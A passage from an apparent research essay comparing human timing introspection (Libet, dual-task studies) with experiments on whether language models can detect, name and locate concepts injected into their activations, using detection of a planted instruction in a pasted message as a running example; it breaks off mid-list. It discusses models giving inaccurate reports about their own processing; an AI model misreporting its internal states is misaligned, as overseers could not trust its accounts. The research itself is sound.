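| Actually moving | 86 ms before muscle activity |
| Feeling the pulse | 47 ms before the pulse |

In series of movements that participants described as entirely spontaneous, the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage over the scalp, typically started about 535 ms before muscle activity, or roughly 350 ms before the reported urge to move. When participants had planned some of the movements, it started about 800 ms before the reported urge. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding on it.

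This conclusion relies on comparing clock reports with brain recordings, and the reports have some odd features. People reported feeling the pulse before it came and moving before their muscles were active. Libet and colleagues suggest that the latter might reflect the brain's outgoing command rather than the movement itself. Participants also placed the urge about 50 ms earlier when they had timed their movements first in the same session.

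The researchers did try to check the method. In half the sessions, participants gave an order report instead of a clock reading. The spot stopped somewhere on the dial, and they said whether their urge had come before that position, after it or at the same time. In one series, the stopping positions ran from 400 ms before muscle activity to 200 ms after it, in steps of 15 ms. The participant answered "urge first" 19 times and "together" 8 times. Counting each "together" as half, this gives an estimate of

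$$200 - 15 \times (19 + 4) = -145 \text{ ms},$$

or 145 ms before muscle activity. The two methods gave similar results overall, but both required people to match an inner event to the position of a moving spot, so they could share an error. The skin pulse reveals the size of that error for a touch. It can't do the same for an urge, as Libet and colleagues acknowledge, since nobody has an independent record of when an urge becomes conscious.

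Later work has made the clock look less trustworthy. *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* reports that changing the clock's settings shifts the time at which people say their intention began. According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, which reviews the evidence, the reports are at best imprecise, and at worst people have no access to their intentions and make up an account from what they perceive during and after the action.

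Two experiments tested this by changing what happened after the act. Banks and Isham, in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act* (2009), played a beep 5 to 60 ms after people acted, to suggest that they had moved later than they had. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except 5 ms, the reported time of the decision came after the muscles had started the movement. In the second experiment, people saw their own hand on video, and a 120 ms delay in the video moved the reported time of the decision 44 ms later.

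Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007), in *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, applied a magnetic pulse over the presupplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, after people had acted. The pulse made people report an earlier time for their intention and a later time for their action. The effect was about as large when the pulse came 200 ms after the action as when it came immediately.

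If people read off a time that their brains had stored before the movement, a late beep or pulse should not change their answers. Banks and Isham conclude that people mostly infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted, and that any earlier brain event has at most a small influence. The video result may not support so strong a conclusion. If people averaged several cues, the sight of the hand would have a weight of 44/120, or about 37 percent, and the rest could include some trace of the decision. Lau and colleagues also explain their results as the brain combining noisy cues. On either account, people often form part of their answer after the event.

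These experiments also make it less impressive that Libet's participants consistently placed wanting to move before moving. That order is presumably right, but anyone who knows what a decision is would put it before the action, just as anyone who understands the spider question would put the animal before its legs. Getting the order right is therefore poor evidence that people perceived it.

### A wait that people fail to notice

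People also miss delays in their own thinking. When two tasks overlap, the second response is slower than usual. The standard explanation is that the brain can choose only one response at a time, so the second task has to wait. Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on introspection*, asked people to estimate their response times after each trial. The estimates closely followed the real times for a single task, but when two tasks overlapped, they did not include the delay at all.

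Bratzke and Bryce (2022), in *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, repeated the test with sixteen people, who classified a tone as high or low and then a symbol as plus or minus. People took 255 ms longer to respond to the symbol when it followed the tone by 50 ms than when it followed by 1,250 ms. But they estimated that they had responded faster after the shorter gap (561 ms) than after the longer one (683 ms).

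The same people were much better at estimating how long the whole trial took. On average, these estimates correlated at 0.70 with the real durations, compared with 0.24 for estimates of the second response. People who estimated whole trials first also seemed to carry the pattern over to their later estimates of single responses, which would explain why they got the direction of the effect wrong. They may have been inferring how long single responses took from what they knew about the whole trial.

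In *Mapping introspection's blind spot* (2010), Marti and colleagues tried to reconstruct the full sequence by asking people for four timing estimates on each trial. People's estimates of when they decided closely followed the objective measures, but they were largely unaware that processing of the second stimulus had been delayed while they dealt with the first. Marti and colleagues proposed that the second stimulus becomes conscious only when the first task frees the brain's central resources. If so, a person could sincerely report finishing with the tone before the symbol appeared, when the symbol had already been on the screen.

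A later result makes this explanation doubtful. Bryce and Bratzke (2021), in *The surprising role of stimulus modality in the dual-task introspective blind spot*, had participants recreate trials by placing markers for stimuli and responses on a timeline. Participants missed the delay in three experiments where the tone came first, but noticed it in three others where the visual stimulus came first. A general limit on consciousness should affect both arrangements.

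Bryce and Bratzke suggest that memory explains the difference, because the brain stores and rehearses sounds and images differently. They found this pattern by accident while varying other features of the tasks, so the memory explanation needs its own tests. Still, a person may experience events in one order and not remember that order well when they report it.

### Reports that track a decision

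Some reports of when people decide are better than the criticisms of Libet might suggest. In *Subjective reports of stimulus, response, and decision times in speeded tasks* (2010), Miller and colleagues asked people to respond quickly to a tone and then report when they heard it, decided, or pressed the key. They checked how often the reported decision times were implausibly early or late, and whether changes to the task shifted the reports as they should. Across four experiments, they found the reports "not very accurate" but possibly usable for some purposes.

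*Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation* (Kang, Petzschner and colleagues, 2017) provides stronger evidence. Five people watched a cloud of dots drift left or right for up to 0.8 seconds. After a delay, they reported the direction, then set a clock to the moment they felt they had decided. The researchers had no direct record of that moment, so they used a model of decision-making to test the reports.

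According to the model, the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for "left" or "right". Let $C$ be the strength of the motion, $\kappa$ the person's sensitivity to it and $B$ the height of the threshold. Ignoring a small bias towards one side, the average reported time and the probability of a correct choice are

$$t = \frac{B}{\kappa C}\tanh(\kappa B C) + t_{ND}, \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\kappa B C}}.$$

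The term $t_{ND}$ covers everything other than gathering evidence, such as the time the signal takes to reach the decision process and any error in recalling the clock. Because $B$ and $\kappa$ appear in both formulas, researchers can estimate them from the clock reports alone and then predict how often the person chooses correctly.

For the first participant, Kang and colleagues estimated $B$ at 0.62, $\kappa$ at 40.4 and $t_{ND}$ at 131 ms. At a motion strength of 3 percent, the formulas give an average reported time of about 456 ms and 82 percent correct choices. At 12 percent, they give 258 ms and almost no errors. Such predictions closely matched the real choices of four of the five participants.

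Kang and colleagues tested whether people just set the clock later when a trial felt harder. They generated many artificial sets of reports that also got later as difficulty increased, and these predicted the choices badly unless they were nearly identical to the real reports. The researchers also looked at trials in which the reports implied a decision about halfway through the display. Motion in the first half of these trials influenced the choice more than motion in the second half, as expected if people had stopped gathering evidence by then.

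This is good evidence that trained people can track changes in when they decide, but much weaker evidence that they can correctly place a decision relative to another event. Among the four participants whose reports worked, $t_{ND}$ ranged from 131 to 790 ms. Neural recordings suggest that visual signals take about 200 ms to reach the decision process. If that holds for all four, one person's clock settings were about 590 ms too late and another's about 70 ms too early. A constant error like this doesn't affect comparisons between one decision and the next, but it could easily reverse the reported order of a decision and a sound.

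### Slow steps and items held in mind

People report timing better when their thinking proceeds in steps they attend to. They miss the waiting time when two tasks overlap, but their estimates include the extra time it takes to switch between tasks that don't overlap, as *Timing of internal processes* notes. Visual search is another test. In *Biological Stress Reactivity and Introspective Sensitivity*, participants look for a letter among up to twelve, shown for 200 ms. An X among Ts seems to pop out, while finding an L requires attention to the letters. After each search, participants rate how many letters they feel they scanned.

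Reyes and Sackur used such ratings in 2014 and concluded that people can monitor the search itself, even after allowing for what they could learn from their response times and eye movements. In *Introspection during short-term memory scanning*, they asked the same kind of question about searching through items held in memory. A count of steps doesn't give their order, but it does show some sensitivity to how the process unfolded.

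In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued that people can reliably report information they attended to while it was in short-term memory. Thinking aloud shouldn't change how people think much, they argued, if people only say what they would have attended to anyway. They attributed many inaccurate reports, including some that Nisbett and Wilson had collected, to questions about things people had never attended to, so that people had to infer an answer instead of remembering one.

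Suppose someone multiplies 23 by 14 in their head by finding 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 4 = 92, then adding them to get 322. They hold each result in mind for a second or more. If they say they found 92 first, they may well be right, and they could not have inferred this from the problem, because the two products can be found in either order. The report is therefore a better test of access to their own processing than a claim to have found both products before the sum, which they could infer from the method. But if someone recalls the answer to 6 × 7 at once, then on Ericsson and Simon's account we would not expect a useful report of the steps, because none of them entered short-term memory.

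### What makes a human report better or worse

The most important condition for judging order accurately is that the interval between the events be long compared with the noise and bias in the judgment. An interval of a few seconds is usually much larger than an attentional bias or a mismatch in the perceived timing of color and motion. It also helps if the events are of the same kind, because different kinds can have different constant errors, as the clock settings in Kang and colleagues' experiment suggest.

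Morales's *Introspection Is Signal Detection* compares introspection to detecting a faint signal against background noise, and argues that a stronger internal response allows a more reliable judgment. Attending to an event should make it easier to report, but attending to only one of two events can also make it seem earlier than it was. People may therefore report reliably that a vivid event happened but be biased about when it happened.

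Reports also get worse when people have to reconstruct an event that left no separate memory, especially if later cues suggest a plausible time for it. Asking sooner should reduce forgetting, but it can't recover something the person never attended to. It also doesn't rule out inference, since Banks and Isham's participants shifted the times they reported for their decisions to fit a beep that came within 60 ms of the act.

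Whether to believe the proofreader's claim therefore depends on how they read the message. They probably remember the order correctly if they spotted the instruction while skimming and found the misspelling a minute later on a careful second pass. But if they noticed both within a tenth of a second of each other, "I noticed the instruction first" might only mean that the instruction alarmed them more.

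## Whether a model keeps a record of order

A proofreader can report finding the planted instruction before the misspelled name only if they remember the order. A language model's report likewise needs some trace of the order that lasts until the model writes it. The key-value cache keeps the stored results from every token position and layer unchanged, so a trace in them would not fade. But those results may not contain any information from which the model could recover the order at a later position.

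A model that writes from left to right adds one token to its reply at each decoding step, so a record of token position is also a record of the steps. Layer depth and clock time would need separate records.

### Remembering where a passage stood

There is good evidence that models keep a usable record of token position. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. Each model received the full text, with chapter numbers, dates and similar clues removed, and then had to identify which of two 50-word passages had come first. Ninety-seven people who had finished the book within the past 30 days answered the same kind of question.

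People and models were both near chance at ordering passages that were close together. Both improved as the distance grew, and the models reached at least 70 percent for passages far apart. The smaller model's accuracy didn't differ significantly from the human readers', and the larger model beat them only for passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. The models had the whole book in their prompt, while the people relied on memories up to a month old, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the two kinds of memory work alike. But the models' near-chance scores on close passages do show that having the full text available doesn't guarantee knowing which of two neighboring passages came first.

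A reader could often answer from the plot, since a murder comes before its solution. To rule this out, Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed the story. The models did about as well as before, which also makes it unlikely that they relied on a copy of the book in their training data.

The researchers then tried to trace the answers to attention heads, the units within a layer that each run attention separately. For each head, they looked for a single direction $w$ along which its output tracked a passage's place in the text. They fitted these directions on a long list of random nouns, so that meaning couldn't indicate position, and tested them on the shuffled novels and a parliamentary transcript.

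One head in each model stood out. When a passage reappeared in the question, this head attended to the original passage and recovered a code for its position. If $o$ is the head's output and $w$ has length 1, the code is the single number $\langle o, w\rangle$. Suppose it is 0.3 for passage A and 0.8 for passage B, with larger numbers for later positions. The model can then infer that A came first. To test whether the models used this number, the researchers removed it and left the rest of the output alone:

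$$\tilde{o} = o - \langle o, w\rangle\, w.$$

When both passages had a code of zero, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percent, to near chance. Multiplying the code by 1.75 raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9 percent.

Many other heads also stored information about position, but in the smaller model the task depended only on this one. A probe trained on the others could therefore find a record of order that contributes little or nothing to the model's answer. The network seems to learn the code, because the code survived when the researchers switched off the mechanism that Llama models use to encode position, and an untrained network had little of it.

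The head may matter less for the pasted message, which is much shorter than a novel. In a preliminary test, the smaller model had to put four passages in order. With a 500-word text, its rank correlation with the true order was 0.63, meaning it ordered about 82 percent of pairs correctly. Removing the head's contribution lowered this to about 77 percent. With a 25,000-word text, the same change lowered the share from about 66 to 56 percent.

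Models also attach positions to particular events. Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, asked three models whether one sound in a recording came before or after another. In the middle layers, the words naming a sound in the question carried a rough code for where in the recording the sound occurred. Shifting this code towards the start or end of the recording reversed 71 to 84 percent of the answers that had pointed the other way, but didn't reliably change the models' estimates, in seconds, of when the sound began. A model can therefore use a code for "before" and "after" without having anything like a timestamp.

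### When the order of the text and the order of noticing differ

Both experiments concern the order of items in the input. The head that Pink and colleagues found could recover a passage's position even if the network had never represented anything in the passage as odd. In Dennett and Kinsbourne's terms, the code gives the order that the network represents, not the order in which its representations formed.

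These two orders differ when a late clue changes the significance of an earlier sentence. Suppose the name at token 100 is "Jon", a normal spelling, and the signature at token 900 reads "John". The network needs both versions to detect the misspelling, so it can't do so before token 900. If it detects the planted instruction at token 800 and layer 12, and the misspelling at token 900 and layer 20, it detects the instruction first under every schedule. But "Jon" still comes first in the text, so a model that answered from the position of "Jon" would wrongly report that it noticed the misspelling first.

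The cache contains evidence for the right answer. The network can store a sign of the instruction from token 800 onwards, but a sign of the mismatch only from token 900. If an attention head retrieved both signs and their positions, the model could report the order in which it noticed the two problems, but retrieving the word "Jon" wouldn't be enough. Pink and colleagues didn't test this, though experiments that ask models to locate an injected concept come closer to doing so.

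A record of noticing would also have to survive later corrections. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, studied sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers tend to assume that the man hunted the deer, until "ran" shows that "the deer" is the subject of a new clause. When a transformer processes "the deer", nothing earlier in the sentence rules out the first reading, and the causal mask prevents the model from revising the cells for those words afterwards.

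To test whether the abandoned reading affected later text, Ding followed the sentence with a similar one about a nurse washing a baby. Averaged over 22 models, the abandoned reading roughly doubled the odds of treating the baby as what the nurse washed (a log-odds increase of 0.72), compared with controls for verbs and punctuation. The log-odds increase was about three quarters of that from a sentence in which the deer really was hunted.

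To find out where this influence came from, Ding replaced the activations at "the deer" with those from a version with a comma after "hunted", which makes the deer the subject from the start. Across the nine models tested, about 37 percent of the effect remained, with almost none in the two largest. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods" left the effect intact.

The cache holds the first reading at an earlier position and evidence for the corrected one at later positions, whereas a person who revises an interpretation might lose the original. A researcher could therefore use probes to reconstruct the change. In seven models, a probe distinguished subjects from objects at such nouns with 96 to 99 percent accuracy.

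This doesn't mean the model could report that it changed its reading. Models often wrongly answer yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer. But the sentences that most often produced this mistake weren't the ones that most affected later writing, so the two tests seem to draw on different things.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked more directly at how a small model, Gemma-2-2b, answers such questions. They compared the features that influenced its reading of an ambiguous sentence with those that influenced its answer to a question about the complete sentence. The two sets did not overlap for one type of sentence and overlapped by 0.2 percent for another. Changing the features involved in reading hardly affected the answers. Some of the features that did affect the answers only made "Yes" or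 "No" more likely.

Their method captures only part of what the network does, and they asked what the sentences meant, not which reading came first. Still, if a model can answer a question about a sentence while making so little use of the features that guided its reading, it might also answer a question about its first impression without using any record of that impression.

When a text gave a meeting as Thursday and then corrected it to Monday, Ding found that "Thursday" still influenced later predictions in eight of nine models. In six models, the influence passed through later positions, including the correction itself. A model might then retain "Thursday" but associate it with the position of the correction, which would give the wrong position for its first belief.

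### Questions asked afterwards

Suppose the user reads the summary and then asks, "Did you notice anything odd in the message?" The causal mask prevents this question from changing any cell that belongs to the message, so it can only affect what the network retrieves and computes from that point on.

A question placed before the text can affect what the model puts into reportable form as it reads. For example, asking Claude for a part of speech made "adjective" reportable while it read the passage. If the question comes after the text, and the network has not already put a misspelling into reportable form, it can do so only at the question or later.

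Reordering a prompt shows how much this restriction can matter. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compared multiple-choice prompts with the passage before or after the question and options. When the passage came last, models did about as badly as with no passage. The final position had access to both the options and the passage, but the models apparently relied on comparing them while processing the options, before the passage was available. The order made very little difference to models that read text in both directions.

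A model can answer a question well even when the question comes after the material it concerns. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested this order in models that process images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 8.1 and 9.5 percentage points lower on two benchmarks when the question came before the image, and four of the five models tested showed the same pattern. A model can use a late question to recover a great deal from processing that the question could not have affected, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had noticed the relevant detail before the user asked.

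The claim "I noticed it while reading" is true in one sense if the cells of the message already encode that "Jon" is a mistake, because the network detected the mistake while reading. Researchers could use a lens to check whether the model could also have reported it then. If the cells encode only the two spellings, and the network first compares them when the user asks, the claim is false, and "I noticed it when you asked" would be accurate.

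The summary can provide some evidence too. If the model wrote "John" where the message first had "Jon", the network probably registered the difference before the later question. But the model could infer this from the changed spelling in its summary, so it could correctly report having registered the difference earlier without remembering it.

A question asked after the model has read a message can create the order that the model reports. Suppose a message contains a misspelled name and a suspicious instruction, and neither is yet in a form the model can report. The user then asks, "Was the name spelled correctly, and did anything look suspicious?" The first half of the question might make the misspelling reportable, and the second half might do the same for the instruction. "I noticed the misspelling first" would then correctly describe the order in which they became reportable, but only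 because of how the user phrased the question. Swapping the two halves could reverse that order without changing how the model read the message.

### Whether anything marks layer depth

The cache stores separate keys and values for each layer. Long after the model has processed a message, a researcher can therefore probe every layer and find, for example, that the model detected an instruction at layer 12 and a misspelling at layer 30. The model can't inspect the cache in the same way, because it would have to compare what attention reads at different layers.

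A network might also store an explicit code for depth, like the one for position. Pink and colleagues didn't look for one, so their results aren't evidence against it. But there is less reason to expect a code for depth. Text often refers back to what came before, so keeping track of position helps a model predict the next word. A record of how many layers a concept took to form has no obvious benefit for prediction.

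Some traces may also be in layers that have little effect on later text. When Ding replaced the activations at "the deer" only in the upper half of the network, the influence of the abandoned reading didn't change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Mistral-7B, because it came from lower layers. A trace of a misspelling that first appears at layer 30 might likewise have little effect on later text, though the experiment tested grammar, not errors.

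### Whether anything marks elapsed time

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* tested whether models, which have no access to a clock, could say which of two tasks would take them longer. On 26 pairs chosen to defeat simple rules of thumb, four models were right 46 to 58 percent of the time. In 11 of the pairs, the task labeled as harder took less time. GPT-5 got only two of these right, so it seems to have been judging difficulty instead of time.

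The models didn't do meaningfully better after completing both tasks, as they should have if the cache had held a usable record of the time spent. When asked how long a finished reply had taken, GPT-4o typically guessed 42 seconds for replies that took 8. These are older models, but a more capable one would lack the same information.

A model can use a record of token position to roughly estimate duration, as long as the writing speed doesn't change. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, six models correctly identified which of two replies took longer to write in 67 to 92 percent of cases. They had no timestamps and mostly cited length. The prompt stated that both replies were written at the same constant speed.

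The estimate fails when the speed changes, unless the model uses other evidence. When the prompt gave token counts along with timestamps showing that the shorter reply had taken longer, the two smallest models were right only 13 and 16 percent of the time. Two reasoning models scored 94 and 99 percent. They were better at deciding which information in the prompt to trust, which is different from remembering time passing.

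Models may not use a record even when it is clear in the text. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examined whether AI agents' decisions about using tools fit people's sense of how much time had passed. Adding a note such as "2 minutes passed" to each message made no difference for most models and improved the fit by at most 1 to 4 percent for the rest.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that Claude's sense of time is probably very different from any animal's, because all past tokens are "equally and jointly available" to its attention mechanism. "Jointly" seems right, but "equally" is a slight overstatement, because results that form near the top of the network are harder to use later and attention heads favor some positions over others. When the model answers the user's question, a single head can read "Jon", the planted instruction and the signature in one step. None of them has faded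 with age, so the model can't judge which came earlier by how faint the memory is. It has to work out the order from position codes or from the content.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out that a conversation doesn't change the model's long-term connections. If the user starts a new chat the next day, without the old text or any notes from it, nothing remains of the first reading. If they paste the whole conversation back in, the network recomputes its activations from the text. The model might then report what it noticed "yesterday" using activations computed only a few seconds earlier.

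## Whether models can read their own earlier states

The key-value cache may contain the evidence a model needs to report the order of its processing, but the model must also be able to read that evidence and put it into words. This is hard to test in ordinary use because nobody knows exactly what the network represented as it processed the text. Concept injection makes it easier to test because the experimenter chooses which concept to add to the model's activations.

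Experiments of this kind have asked models to say that something happened, name it, say where in the text it happened, and recall what they had intended to write. A model would need several of these abilities at once to report truthfully that it noticed the planted instruction before it noticed the misspelled name.

### Detecting that something happened

Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model stayed coherent, said yes before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. At the best injection strength and layer (about two thirds of the way up the network), Opus 4.1 succeeded on roughly 20 percent of trials. Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

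The second number matters as much as the first, since a model that always says yes catches every injection. Psychologists combine the two into a measure called d′:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of real events that someone reports, $F$ is the share of empty trials on which they report one anyway, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. A model that reports an injection on 20 percent of injected trials and 1 percent of clean ones has a d′ of −0.84 − (−2.33), or about 1.5. A model that says yes 95 percent of the time in both cases has a d′ of zero.

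The models detected injected concepts much more often when Lindsey told them about the injections. When Lindsey just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. Lindsey also kept injecting the concept while the model wrote its reply, so the successes don't show that a model can read an *earlier* state.

*Latent Introspection* tests this more directly. The experimenters injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. They had fixed the wording of that exchange in advance, so the text was the same with and without the injection, and any difference in the model's answer had to come through the cache.

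By default, the average probability of "yes" as the next word was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. When the prompt included the document that drew on Janus's post about information flow, along with a summary of Lindsey's results, these figures rose to 0.8 and 39.9 percent. They are probabilities, not counts of the model's answers, but they show that an altered cache can affect a model's reports about its past.

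When the model was asked whether some concept seemed especially salient, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on injected and clean trials) was 68 percent with no document and 84 percent with meaningless filler text. Accuracy can therefore improve without the model learning how introspection could work. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. So a model's answer about an earlier state can depend heavily on wording unrelated to that state.

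The logit lens also showed that Qwen's "no" was misleading. With an injection, "yes" became prominent from around layer 48 of 64, and its probability approached 100 percent near layer 60 before falling sharply in the last few layers. A model that says it noticed nothing while reading a message may still contain information that supports a different answer.

### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought, along with other questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. With a strong injection at the lowest layer, the score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 on the first question and 3.22 on the others. The two effects were almost perfectly correlated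 across 40 combinations of layer and strength, so an apparent detection accuracy of up to 97 percent was not evidence of detection.

This explanation doesn't seem to hold for every model. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions. In *Latent Introspection*, injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with clear answers. But the change reached 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, compared with 39.1 points on the question about injection, so some of the effect could be a general increase in uncertainty.

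*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, offers the best reply to the objection. If detection only required a push in a "yes" direction, reversing the push should prevent it. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma-3-27B usually detected, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference in both directions. For 23 percent of these pairs, the model reported an injection with both directions.

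They also traced part of the mechanism. Some features just above the injected layer respond to the disturbance and suppress features higher up that normally produce a "no". The ability to detect injections appears to come from training on pairs of better and worse replies. The base version of Gemma, which had no such training, claimed to detect an injection on about 42 percent of trials without one, and no more often on trials with one.

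Removing a direction associated with refusals raised the trained model's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false-alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. Much of the increase in detection may come from a greater tendency to say yes. If the original false-alarm rate was 0.5 percent, which a test could easily record as 0, then d′, a measure of sensitivity that accounts for this tendency, rose only from about 1.3 to 1.8.

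### Changes that leave a trace but no report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the broadest negative result. Ferrara altered part of the computation in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on standard test questions, and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 508 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, d′ was 0.0000. A larger test on two of the models gave an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs, which is almost exactly chance.

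The models in the eight-model test failed in different ways. Every readable answer from Qwen2.5-7B was that nothing had changed, while nearly every answer from Mistral-7B was that something had. Both models' activations still contained information about the change. At the altered layer, a probe identified the altered runs with 96 percent accuracy in Qwen and 75 percent in Mistral, and probes at higher layers made no errors on the test examples. After Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen to report such changes, it answered correctly on all 100 unaltered trials and all 100 altered trials, which used directions not seen in training.

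This seriously weakens any argument that a model can report something because the evidence is in its cache. Qwen had the information and could learn to report it, but its yes-or-no answer was the same whether or not the run had been altered. A little of the information did reach the reply, since Qwen's stated confidence averaged 0.62 on altered runs and 0.86 on unaltered ones.

Ferrara also asked the models where the change had occurred. In 967 of 1,184 altered trials, they responded that they could not name a layer, and they gave a layer number in only 88. That is reasonable for a system with no access to the answer, but it gives little reason to expect that models can report layer order.

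The null result covers fewer kinds of events than the paper's conclusion might suggest. Ferrara's interventions, such as zeroing part of the activations or weakening an attention head, gave the model no concept to name. Lindsey's random vectors had a similar problem. They had to be about four times as strong as the usual concept vectors before Opus 4.1 reported anything, and even then it did so on only 9 of 100 trials. Models may respond mainly to disturbances along directions they already use. If so, they could be better at reporting that they detected a misspelling in ordinary text than at reporting arbitrary damage to a layer, though the injection results don't establish this either.

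### Strange text and strange activations

Singh and colleagues accept that some models can distinguish injected trials from clean ones, but question what the models are detecting. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without changing any activations directly. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections.

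The researchers then gave the models a separate option for a manipulated prompt. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original result is compatible with sensitivity to anything unusual. They don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach models to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

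For a report about the pasted message, it doesn't matter much whether the model can distinguish strange text from strange activations. The planted instruction is strange text, so a mechanism that responds to both would be more useful here than one that detects only tampering with activations. The harder problem is that if the misspelling and the instruction both trigger the same signal, the model needs something else to determine which triggered it first.

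### Naming what happened

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) provide evidence that detection often works like a general alarm. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among coherent replies across the layers they tested.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
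|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4–54% | 1–14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32% | 1–13% |

Neither model gave a false alarm on clean trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). When Qwen's output named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" 75 percent of the time. If detection had given Qwen partial access to the injected concept, its mistakes should have been related to that concept.

Some of the detections are also doubtful. With injections at many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said in 29 percent of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still found that, at the better layers, Qwen said yes more often to the real question than to any of the control questions.

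Detection and naming can change separately. Replacing the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept's name, such as "Bread", improved naming more than detection at every layer. Stopping the injection when Qwen began its reply had little effect on detection, but for injections in the upper layers, it made the model mention the concept much less often. The model could answer "yes" based on the earlier injection alone, but often needed the injection to keep pushing it towards the right word to name the concept.

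The timing of the replies fits this account. Qwen's answer on whether it detected an injected thought was often clear from the first word. Its wrong guesses about what the thought was appeared about 12 words in, and correct names took about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. If Qwen said that it sensed something before it knew what it was, the claim would roughly match the order in which the two answers formed during decoding. But the prompt asked first whether there was an injected thought and then what it was about, so any reply that followed the prompt would give the same order.

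*Latent Introspection* seems to provide evidence that a model can name an injected concept from the cache alone, since Qwen chose from a list of nine concepts after the injection had stopped. With the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. Qwen almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

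Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the injection had a lasting effect. A cache altered towards "programming" might make the model favor that item whatever it was asked. Their objection seems right, and it also applies to a test in which Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while Claude read a sentence. Claude could often name the concept when asked for a word it was thinking about, and repeat the sentence when asked to copy it. It can therefore keep the concept apart from the text, but a lasting tendency to say a certain word would still be enough to answer the first question. Claude needed the attention heads that carry J-space content for most of its correct reports of injected concepts, but these heads might just be passing on such a tendency.

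Lederman and Mahowald's results also help explain a failed replication, in which Llama 3.1 405B never met all of Lindsey's criteria in 400 trials. That test used only two concepts and injected them at layer 84 of 126, with further tries at nearby layers. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results from this model at layer 30, and at layer 80 it named the right concept in only 0.7 percent of coherent replies. At that rate, one would expect about three successes in 400 trials, so finding none is not very surprising. The failure does show that the effect can easily disappear when a different layer is used.

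### Saying where it happened

The existing experiments closest to a test of order reports are those on location. Zou and colleagues tested whether a model can tell which of ten token positions, if any, received an injected concept. They averaged the results over six sets of labels for the positions, including digits, letters and words in normal or shuffled order. Guessing among the ten would be right 10 percent of the time.

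| Model | Right position | Right to answer "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Results varied widely between label sets, which the averages don't show. Gemma found the right position 84 percent of the time when the labels were digits in order, but only 39 percent when they were shuffled number words. With shuffled digits, Llama reported a position on 87 percent of trials that had no injection. The researchers had also chosen the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary trials, so the scores don't apply to concepts in general.

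Two controls make the result more convincing. Random vectors of the same size led to accuracy below chance, so the models weren't just finding the position with the largest disturbance. Accuracy was also low when the text contained the concept's name in place of the injection, so the models probably weren't treating the injection as an out-of-place word.

Llama-3.1-8B was one of the models in which Ferrara found no ability to detect changes. Both results can be right because Zou and colleagues used selected concepts, tuned the layer and strength for each model, and offered a fixed set of answers. The same model can therefore appear unable to report its earlier states in one experiment and report them fairly well in another.

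Zou and colleagues also worked out how the models produce the answer. Suppose the injection is at position 6:

1. The concept vector changes the residual stream at position 6. Through attention, the next token picks up information about the change.
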